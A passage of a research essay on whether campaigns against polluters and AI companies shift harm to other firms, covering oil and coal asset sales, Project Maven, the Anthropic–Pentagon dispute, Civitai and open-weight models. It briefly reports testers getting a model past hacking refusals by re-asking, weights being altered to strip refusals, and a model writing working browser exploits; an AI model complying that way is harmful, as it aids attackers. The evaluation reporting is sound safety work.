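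Choi, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Global Carbon Divestment and Firms' Actions*, give a more hopeful account of the same years. In countries where financial institutions sold their shares in high-emission industries, listed companies in those industries reduced the emissions from their own operations. A company's own emissions also fall when it sells a plant, so that result alone doesn't show that the companies cleaned up the plants they kept. But they also spent more on equipment, research and green innovation, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had only been selling plants.

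### Oil and gas fields

Malek, Baxter and colleagues examined 2,995 oil and gas deals from 2017 to 2021 for *Transferred Emissions*, a report by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group. In 155 of them, worth $86.4 billion, assets moved from a company with a net-zero goal (a promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to zero on balance) to one without. Only 71 deals went the other way. The imbalance was greater in 2021, at 34 deals against 9. Still, the 155 deals were only about 5% of the total, and most deals were between companies with no climate commitments.

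EDF classified every company by the promises it had made by early 2022, even for deals five years earlier. That makes sense for working out who is responsible for a field now. But a company that sold a field in 2017 and set a net-zero goal in 2021 can't have sold it to meet that goal. This problem affects the 2021 figures least.

Companies also sell fields for reasons unrelated to climate. Occidental Petroleum sold $9.2 billion of assets to pay off debt, and ExxonMobil used sales to fund share buybacks. Some companies specialise in extracting the last oil from old fields, and a large producer that sells to one of them would appear in EDF's count even if nobody had campaigned against it. But pressure clearly matters in some cases. Shell has called asset sales "a key part of our efforts" to reach net zero by 2050.

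The Umuechem field in the Niger Delta is EDF's clearest example of a sale that increased *flaring*, the burning of gas that comes up with the oil. Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold the field in January 2021 to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, owned by the Nigerian group Heirs Holdings. All three sellers had promised to end routine flaring, but the buyer had not. Communities near the field had campaigned against flaring since the early 2000s. Satellites detected almost no routine flaring from 2013 until the sale. Afterwards the field burned about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week.

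If the flares burn cleanly, that comes to roughly 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is small for the oil industry but not for people living beside the flares. The field had gone more than seven years with almost no routine flaring, so the increase after the sale is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the new owner wanted to triple the field's oil production, and Malek and colleagues don't compare the flaring with the amount of oil produced. The extra flaring may have come from pumping more oil, handling the gas less carefully, or both. The researchers also don't show why the three companies sold. The sale raised emissions, but this counts as leakage from climate campaigns only if those campaigns led to the sale.

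In July 2021, Apache sold about 2,100 wells in Texas to Slant Operating, a small company backed by private equity. Of these, 859 were inactive, and inactive wells can leak methane until they are plugged. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region. At its usual pace, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug the ones it bought. Production from the working wells also rose under Slant.

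EDF's other Texas example is weaker. Its title attributes "significantly higher flaring" to the sale of Oasis Petroleum's fields in the Delaware Basin, but the fields had flared heavily under Oasis too, and the rate didn't fundamentally change in the six months after the sale. Flaring across the basin fell by 38%, so the new owner may have missed an improvement that others made, but Oasis might have missed it too.

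EDF chose all three examples from deals it already considered risky, in places with good data, and says they aren't representative. The examples, especially Umuechem, show that a sale can increase emissions, but not how often this happens.

### Power plants that closed instead

Owners of American power plants seldom seem to sell them to escape pressure. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of electricity from plants owned by listed American utilities fell from 70% to 54%, as private equity, foreign companies and large investors such as pension funds increased their share. But *The Shifting Finance of Electricity Generation* (Andonov and Rauh, 2024) found that utilities tended to close their old plants and their coal plants rather than sell them. They mostly sold newer gas plants.

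The new owners didn't run fossil fuel plants harder than the utilities had. Private equity closed plants at about the same rate as utilities did. Foreign companies kept them open longer. They would have had to close twice as many as they did to match the others, but that is only 1.4 more closures a year nationwide.

Private equity even made some plants cleaner. *Private Equity and Gas Emissions* (Bai and Wu, 2026) compared 102 American fossil fuel plants that private equity firms bought with similar plants they didn't buy. Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity fell by 4.2% after the purchase, and the plants didn't produce more electricity, so total emissions should have fallen too. Almost all the improvement came from burning less fuel for the same output, which also saved the owners money. Spending on pollution control didn't change significantly.

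That helps explain why the chemical plants in Duchin's study didn't get cleaner. A power company that wastes less coal or gas has a lower fuel bill, but a chemical plant may gain nothing from capturing a toxic by-product. Duchin and his colleagues also left out private equity buyers, and Bai and Wu found no improvement when other kinds of companies bought power plants. Private owners aren't always worse, though. Bai and Wu cite research by Bellon on American oil and gas companies, in which private equity reduced toxic pollution where the owner risked having to pay for the damage and increased it where that risk was low.

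Darmouni and Zhang (2024), in *Brown Capital (Re)Allocation*, traced who owned the emissions of every coal power plant in the European Union from 2015 to 2022. Private companies' share doubled, rising by 12 percentage points, while the share belonging to investors in listed companies fell by 9. When Darmouni and Zhang separated sales from changes in how much the plants ran, they found that listed companies' share had fallen because those companies closed plants or ran them less, not because they sold them to private companies.

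Private companies bought the plants mainly from governments. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, sold its German coal plants to EPH, a private company. Local governments and foreign states cut their combined share of Europe's coal emissions from 27% to 14%, entirely through sales. National governments that owned plants at home were the slowest to scale them down.

Darmouni and Zhang attribute the difference to which emissions each owner wants to reduce. An owner that cares only about the emissions on its own books gets the same reduction from selling a plant as from closing it, and selling brings in money. An owner that cares about total emissions has a reason to close it. In their model, emissions would have fallen by 12 percentage points less if listed companies had cared only about their own books and buyers had been able to borrow freely. Each factor accounts for about half of that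 12-point difference.

A plant that a company decides to close may keep running, because a government can buy it to protect jobs or the electricity supply. Germany spent $8 billion and Poland $4 billion on coal assets from listed companies in 2022 and 2023. In the model, almost half of the units that listed companies closed would have been candidates for government purchase.

### When it matters who can borrow

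Selling a plant changes very little if the plant makes money and the buyer can run it without further investment. Whatever the buyer paid, it makes sense to keep running the plant as long as revenue covers the running costs. A low sale price hurts the seller, and it may discourage companies from building more plants that they expect to have trouble selling.

The cost of borrowing matters more when a plant needs money to stay open. Suppose an old coal plant needs a $50 million overhaul, after which it would earn $9 million a year for ten years. Those earnings are worth about $60 million today to an owner who can borrow at 8%, so the overhaul is worth doing. At 15% they are worth about $45 million, which is less than the overhaul costs, so the plant closes. Selling the plant wouldn't keep it open if every likely buyer faced the higher rate.

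Making capital more costly for polluters can also do harm, because they need money to buy cleaner equipment. Bai and Wu cite a study by Hartzmark and Shue in which easier financing for heavily polluting companies brought large environmental benefits. Restricting finance makes the most sense for an activity like burning coal, where the aim is closure and filters can't solve the main problem.

Coal is also the industry that banks have most often promised to stop financing. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) asked whether coal companies that lost their banks found others. They scored the strictness of each bank's policy and used each company's borrowing from 2009 to 2013, before the policies, to measure its exposure to banks that later left coal. Oberthür used the same kind of design to study campaigns and Brazilian municipalities.

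An increase of one standard deviation in exposure cut a company's yearly borrowing by about 20%. Green and Vallee found no sign that companies replaced the money by turning to new lenders without such policies or by issuing shares. Some existing lenders may have taken a larger part of each loan, which the data record poorly. But the companies' total long-term debt also fell, so unrecorded lending can't have replaced all the lost money. Whitehaven, an Australian coal producer, described its banking relationships as strong in 2020, but in 2023 its finance chief said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

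Exposed companies also closed more plants. After 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure made a coal plant 41% more likely to retire in a given year. Plants that stayed open emitted less, probably because they ran less. The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* put the total reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from 2015 to 2021 at one gigatonne, but the journal version lowers the estimate to 0.62. For comparison, coal emits more than ten gigatonnes a year worldwide.

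The fall in borrowing doesn't directly explain the closures, because it was concentrated in mining companies, whereas the closures were of power plants. Green and Vallee suggest, plausibly, that power companies could still borrow for cleaner projects, so they may have closed coal plants without borrowing less overall. Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the borrowing estimate, so it depends on a handful of lenders, much as Oberthür's estimate depended on a handful of meatpackers. If coal plants with less exposed owners ran more to replace the lost electricity, the true saving would be smaller than the estimate.

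Other attempts to cut off lending have achieved less. In Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain kinds of borrowers, but the borrowers replaced all of the lost money with loans from elsewhere. Another study found that banks with policies against mining coal by removing mountaintops kept lending to the companies involved. Green and Vallee think coal as a whole was different because most of the banks kept their promises and because they had been providing about 60% of the industry's debt financing. The share of the market covered matters for lenders as it does for soy traders, though 60% would have been far too low to stop reshuffling in most of the crop markets. Replacing a bank is harder than replacing a soy buyer, because a new lender has to learn a borrower's business before it will risk much money.

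### Conditions that bind the buyer

A seller can try to protect campaigners' gains by writing them into the sale contract. Malek and colleagues suggest that oil companies require buyers to disclose emissions and follow good practice on methane, flaring and plugging old wells. They also suggest that the banks advising on a deal help to include such terms. At Umuechem, a clause could have required the buyer to keep routine flaring near zero. In Texas, Apache could have required Slant to plug a certain number of wells a year, or to set money aside for the work.

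Conditions like these lower the price a buyer will pay, so the seller bears at least part of the cost. The seller also has little reason to go to court over flaring at a field it no longer owns. A clause would work better if a regulator or an affected community could enforce it too, and if it passed to the next owner when the buyer sold. Even then, a small company that runs out of money can't plug its wells, which is a reason to collect the money for plugging them at the time of the sale.

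Sellers would have more reason to accept the cost if a sale without conditions stopped improving their record. Malek and colleagues want investors to ask oil companies how much of each year's fall in emissions came from selling assets. Duchin and colleagues suggest in their draft that ratings should include pollution from a company's suppliers and partners. Ratings would then still count a plant's pollution against a company that sold it to a supplier and kept buying its output, but not against one that sold it to an unrelated buyer and cut all ties.

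## AI work that one company refused and others took on

When a company stops providing a service, its customer can hire another supplier. If the new supplier does the same work, the outcome is much like that of selling a plant or an oil field. This has happened with AI twice at the Pentagon and once at a website for image models. These are single episodes with nothing to compare them with, so they can't be used to calculate a leakage rate like the ones for soy, but they show where the work went and how long the move took.

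### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Google had an 18-month contract to supply algorithms that interpreted the video, and The Washington Times (2018) reported that the algorithms were meant partly to improve the targeting of drone strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that other large technology companies had also wanted the contract.

The contract became public in March 2018, and the pressure to drop it came from Google's own staff. Firstpost reported that more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned. On 1 June executives told staff that Google wouldn't renew. But The Intercept (2018) reported that the company would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and hadn't ruled out other military AI contracts.

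That gave the Pentagon nine months to find a successor. The Next Web (2019) reported that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, had taken over by December 2019. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Palantir's software was as good as Google's, because the work is military, but the programme clearly survived. If the harm is the use of AI in drone targeting, as the protesters believed, most or all of it probably leaked to the new supplier within a year and a half of Google's announcement.

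The protest had a longer effect on Google itself. The company published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google agreed in 2026 to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

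### Anthropic's two limits

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, arose because Anthropic had set its own limits on military use and the Pentagon, a customer, wanted them removed. The case tests how easily a buyer can replace a supplier that refuses. Because no campaign started the dispute, it is not evidence on whether campaigners can get a supplier to refuse.

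US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that lawmakers hadn't written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, since it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or shut the model down.

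The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept and said he had many other vendors to choose from. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He would have had less reason to make that threat if good substitutes were plentiful.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

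Courts have disagreed about the label. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by 2–1, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude again. The California judge accepted that it can choose any AI vendor.

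### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Late on the day of the ban, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). On 1 May the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX.

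Moving the work took much longer. In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Palantir's Maven system, which had used Claude to analyse intelligence, had switched months earlier. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The changeover had taken about seven months, a month longer than planned. Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months of that time, so the military still had an AI model while it switched.

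Most of those who vouch for the replacements have a stake in the matter. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster than either. But he had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its designation. Palantir's technology chief said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but his company runs Maven and is unlikely to say otherwise.

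One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which can't build agents or work inside an email inbox, so a better model on the same platform might not have helped much.

The government's conduct is better evidence that the rivals couldn't match Anthropic at everything. In April, weeks after the ban, Anthropic began offering its new Mythos model to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. The California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, had started using Mythos. Government officials were still discussing the model with Anthropic in late August.

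Whether harm leaks to other companies also depends on what kind of work moved. In Google's case, the Pentagon found a new supplier for the work the protesters objected to. Anthropic, by contrast, had been willing to do most of the work it lost, such as sorting intelligence. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the Pentagon had no plans to use AI for it. Replacing Claude would therefore leak the harms Anthropic had in mind only if a rival's model did one of the two things Anthropic had ruled out, which depends partly on what the new contracts allow.

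### What the rivals agreed to

The terms below come from the California court's order, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and Nolan's account of Google's deal.

| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | No access to the model after delivery |
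| OpenAI (after changes on 2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from brokers | Model can't independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control | Keeps its own safety filters and runs the model only in the cloud |
| Google | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance, but no enforceable duty | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight, but no enforceable duty | Must change its safety filters if the government asks |

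OpenAI says its contract protects people better than Anthropic's original one did. It has a point about enforcement, because Anthropic had to trust the military to keep to the bans, while OpenAI can run filters and have its own staff watch for violations. But the weapons clause forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so a later government couldn't loosen them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that the rest might undermine these assurances.

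Google's terms look weaker. Bullock reads them as allowing the government to do anything lawful with Gemini and requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the way.

A buyer with several AI suppliers can send each job to one whose contract allows it, so the loosest contract may matter more than the average. If the company offering that contract has a good enough model, the other companies' limits may constrain the buyer very little. Limits that only some companies adopt are therefore less useful here than they were for soy. The soy traders outside the moratorium could handle only about a tenth of the Amazon's crop, while an AI company can serve another large customer as soon as it has enough chips to run the model.

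### Image models removed from Civitai

Payment companies can put more pressure on a website than most campaigners can, because the site may not survive without them. The news site 404 Media repeatedly reported that some users of Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, made sexual images of real people without their consent. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first tightened its content rules and stopped people earning money from models of real people, 404 Media reported. Its card processor still dropped the site, and card payments stopped on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

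The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as the payment companies, so the payment companies may not be the only cause of the ban.

Users organised to save copies of the models before they disappeared. 404 Media found that within weeks users had re-posted more than 5,000 of them on another model-sharing site. A copied model is identical to the original, so it worked just as well for anyone able to run it. Copying a model also costs less than moving farm or oil production.

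But besides storing files, Civitai let customers pay to generate images on the site itself, which suits people without the skill or equipment to run a model. An archive of files doesn't replace that service. The number of re-posted models is a poor measure of how many abusive images people went on to make, so the ban could have reduced the harm considerably even though thousands of the models remained available.

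The new host was itself a prominent target, a company worth billions of dollars. The payment companies probably had less influence over it because people could download the models there for free. Other users moved to a rival of Civitai's that did depend on payment processors, and in July that site, under the same pressure, announced restrictions on content depicting celebrities.

### What a refusal can still change

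Although others quickly took over the work, Anthropic's refusal still appears to have improved the contract of the company that replaced it. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the earlier rate, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

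By 2 March, three days after the first announcement, OpenAI had published the stricter wording on surveillance. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the change to the backlash, although OpenAI and the Pentagon hadn't yet signed the new language when it was published. OpenAI was the kind of target Baron recommends, because people can replace its consumer product in a minute, and Anthropic had just given them a reason to compare the two companies.

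The effect had worn off by the time Google made its deal about two months later. That deal had looser terms and attracted less attention. Around a thousand employees signed a protest letter, compared with more than 4,600 in 2018, and the company went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that its rivals had already signed, and that refusing might bring legal and commercial trouble.

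Anthropic's experience made that last argument more convincing. The company told the California court that the full penalties could cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. Some contractors had built Claude into their products and had to redesign them. But most of these costs came from the government's punishment rather than the refusal itself, since Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

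According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. The employees are among the people best placed to refuse such work next. But the supporters were objecting to the government's treatment of Anthropic, and would not necessarily all have set the same limits.

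The Pentagon has meanwhile made agreements with eight suppliers to avoid relying on a single model again. Michael told reporters that doing so had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had depended on Claude partly because OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until it considered its safeguards ready. Replacing Claude took only seven months even though the military had no other model in place when Anthropic refused, so replacing any one of the new suppliers should be quicker.

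## Whether pressure on Western AI labs reaches open-weight and foreign developers

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other American companies. Other users can also switch to Chinese models or to *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AI safety campaigners have put little direct pressure on the developers of either.

### Whom the campaigns target

Most protests over AI safety have taken place outside the offices of a few famous companies. Stop AI, a Californian group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The people who uninstalled ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal in 2026 were also punishing a well-known company. Campaigners following Baron's advice on choosing a target would have picked the same companies.

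Campaigners know that if one lab pauses, its rivals might not. One of the London hunger strikers asked DeepMind to stop releasing new frontier models on the condition that the other companies did the same. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide pause on training AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. Under its proposal, all UN members would sign a treaty, and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would approve large training runs. PauseAI urges the United States, or California, to start alone, but accepts that no country or company will pause for long if others don't.

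The treaty would cover any model with more than a trillion parameters, any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and any expected to outperform GPT-4. The last test matters most for Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a third of GPT-4's total. Yet all three score far above GPT-4. Inspectors who counted only chips and computing time could miss such models.

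The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes safety grades twice a year for leading developers, including Chinese and French ones. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a two-page summary of the July edition, gives their aim as "creating reputational pressure".

### Who has promised what

In May 2024, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. The companies included Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

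The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 covers only American companies. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord is one page long and has no penalties. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although they attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. In December the six signatories promised to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

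The table compares the nine developers in the institute's July index.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul in May 2024 | Full safety framework published by June 2026 | Signed the White House accord | Place in the July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1st (C+) |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Google | 3rd (C) |
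| Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4th |
| Z.ai (China) | Yes | No | No | 5th or 6th |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | No | No | 5th or 6th |
| xAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of SpaceX | 7th (F) |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | 8th (F) |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | No | 9th (F) |

Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul and still had no full framework two years later, so a list of signatories overstates coverage, as it did for soy traders in the Cerrado. But the grades don't divide neatly between Western and Chinese companies. Two Chinese companies finished above xAI, whose owner is one of the best-known people in the world. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December, Meta scored 1.10 out of 4 and xAI 1.17, while the three Chinese companies scored between 0.98 and 1.12. Being Western and well known evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will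 respond to this kind of pressure.

These grades average the opinions of seven experts, and because they reward publication, a company that tests carefully but says little about it will score low. More worryingly, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The objection about rivals has already had an effect here, because the possibility that work would move elsewhere gave companies a reason to promise less, whether or not any would have moved.

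Open-weight models also escape much of the government's checking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing cyber risk has so far applied to certain closed models but no open-source ones.

### What Chinese developers and authorities do

Chinese developers face more legal requirements than their lack of frameworks suggests. Since 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its model. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated content. But these rules apply to services inside China, so someone who downloads the weights in another country can ignore them.

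The index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected this regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. But they credited Z.ai with some safety research and Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". That passivity suggests that a change in Chinese rules would alter what several companies do at once, which matters to anyone looking for leverage.

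*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives rare evidence of the safeguards one of these companies builds into its models. GLM-5.2 refused most requests for help with hacking when the purpose was obviously malicious. It answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than other Chinese models, though far more than American ones. But it never refused when testers asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks without stating a harmful purpose. So Z.ai does train its models to refuse some requests, even though few Western campaigners have mentioned the company.

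### How far behind the open-weight models are

For most of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones. From January to May, Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, showed an average lag of four months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December.

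Raschka also lists Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, at 177 days behind. Open-weight and foreign developers therefore overlap only in part, and Amazon, which is based in Seattle, is one of the gaps in the White House accord. According to Epoch AI's data, Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

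Hacking ability has been a particular concern. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a somewhat longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Barry used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened. But AISI had warned that its figure might not last, because closed models had improved unusually fast that April.

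The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On one set of school competition maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, which no developer could have trained on, they scored 42% and 80%. All of these lags are also measured between release dates, so they understate the leading companies' real lead if those companies hold their best models back.

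Use is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different companies' models, are Chinese, but that most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. By revenue, the Chinese developer Z.ai is far smaller than Anthropic. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and had doubled its revenue every year since 2022. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in August at a rate of $65 billion a year. If Z.ai's revenue doubled again in 2026, it would be about a third of one percent of that. Revenue understates how much people use Z.ai's models, though, because anyone can run them without paying Z.ai.

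Cloutier and colleagues think the summer of 2026 was a turning point. They believe that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, add new filters and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, because people can copy the file and run it on machines that nobody monitors, as they did with the image models that Civitai removed.

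Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, because a user with the weights can alter them until the refusals stop. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without altering the weights, just by asking again a few times.

Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws in its Firefox browser before users receive them in an update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the AI model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A model can be months behind the best and still be good enough for an attacker.

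A soy trader makes a new buying decision each harvest, so campaigners who lose one year can win the next. With AI developers, campaigners need to act before a model is published, because publication is irreversible and later pressure can affect only the next model.

### How much delay a pause could buy

**Toy example 3: a pause.** Suppose all the leading companies stop developing new models for 12 months, and the best outsiders are four months behind. If the outsiders continue at their usual pace, they catch up after four months and end the year eight months beyond the point where the leaders stopped. The leaders would have been 12 months beyond it, so the pause delays the world's most advanced AI by four months. At that pace, a longer pause wouldn't add to the delay, because the delay can't exceed the outsiders' original lag.

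The eight lost months are a coverage gap, not leakage in the strict sense, because the outsiders did only what they would have done anyway. Leakage would mean that the pause sped them up, for instance because staff or customers moved to them. At 1.25 times their usual pace, they would finish the year 11 months past the leaders' stopping point, cutting the delay to one month. If they slowed to half their usual pace because they had less to copy, they would finish only two months past it, and the delay would be ten months.

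If only one company pauses, the starting lag is much smaller. In April 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other on Epoch AI's index, or roughly two months, since eight points corresponded to about four months. The margins of error were too wide to rank them reliably. A campaign that persuaded only one of the four to pause would probably delay the frontier by weeks. Persuading the last of them would do the most good, as with the refiners that Austindo sold to.

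No study seems to measure a leakage rate for AI. The claims below about who would move are mostly inferences from pay, spending and companies' past behaviour.

### What would move if a leader slowed

Users can move fastest, but a slowdown gives them little reason to at first. A lab that stops developing new models can keep selling its existing ones, and customers would leave only when a rival had something clearly better or cheaper. That rival would probably be another closed American model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable and more widely useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for people whose work varies from day to day. Open models can be cheaper, however. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network cost about $85 to run with Claude and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. But customers who were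 happy with last spring's quality already had that cheaper option before any lab paused.

Researchers seem even less likely to go to Chinese or open-weight developers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Some people have left large labs for smaller open-weight ones such as Mistral, so some researchers would still make that move. But a researcher who wanted to keep working on the most advanced systems would have several better-paid offers nearby.

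More leakage could happen through computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, combined. If Anthropic slowed down and bought a tenth less, and the two could buy all of that, they could double their own supply. But other American companies would outbid them for most of it, and US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad through cloud companies, and smugglers get some across the border. This leakage would work through prices, as it does in other industries, and would be just as hard to trace.

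Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would run short of funds first, perhaps by late 2026, and that their models would suffer three to nine months later. That may be wrong, since investors are difficult to predict and Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January to about $65 billion in July. But if the prediction is right for other labs, a pause by the leaders could rescue them, because they would have much longer to earn back the cost of a model than they do now, when a better one appears every few months.

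### Followers need someone to follow

An opposing argument is that slowing the leading labs would also slow their followers. The followers spend at most a tenth as much on computing power yet stay within months of the frontier, which would be very hard if they had to discover everything themselves.

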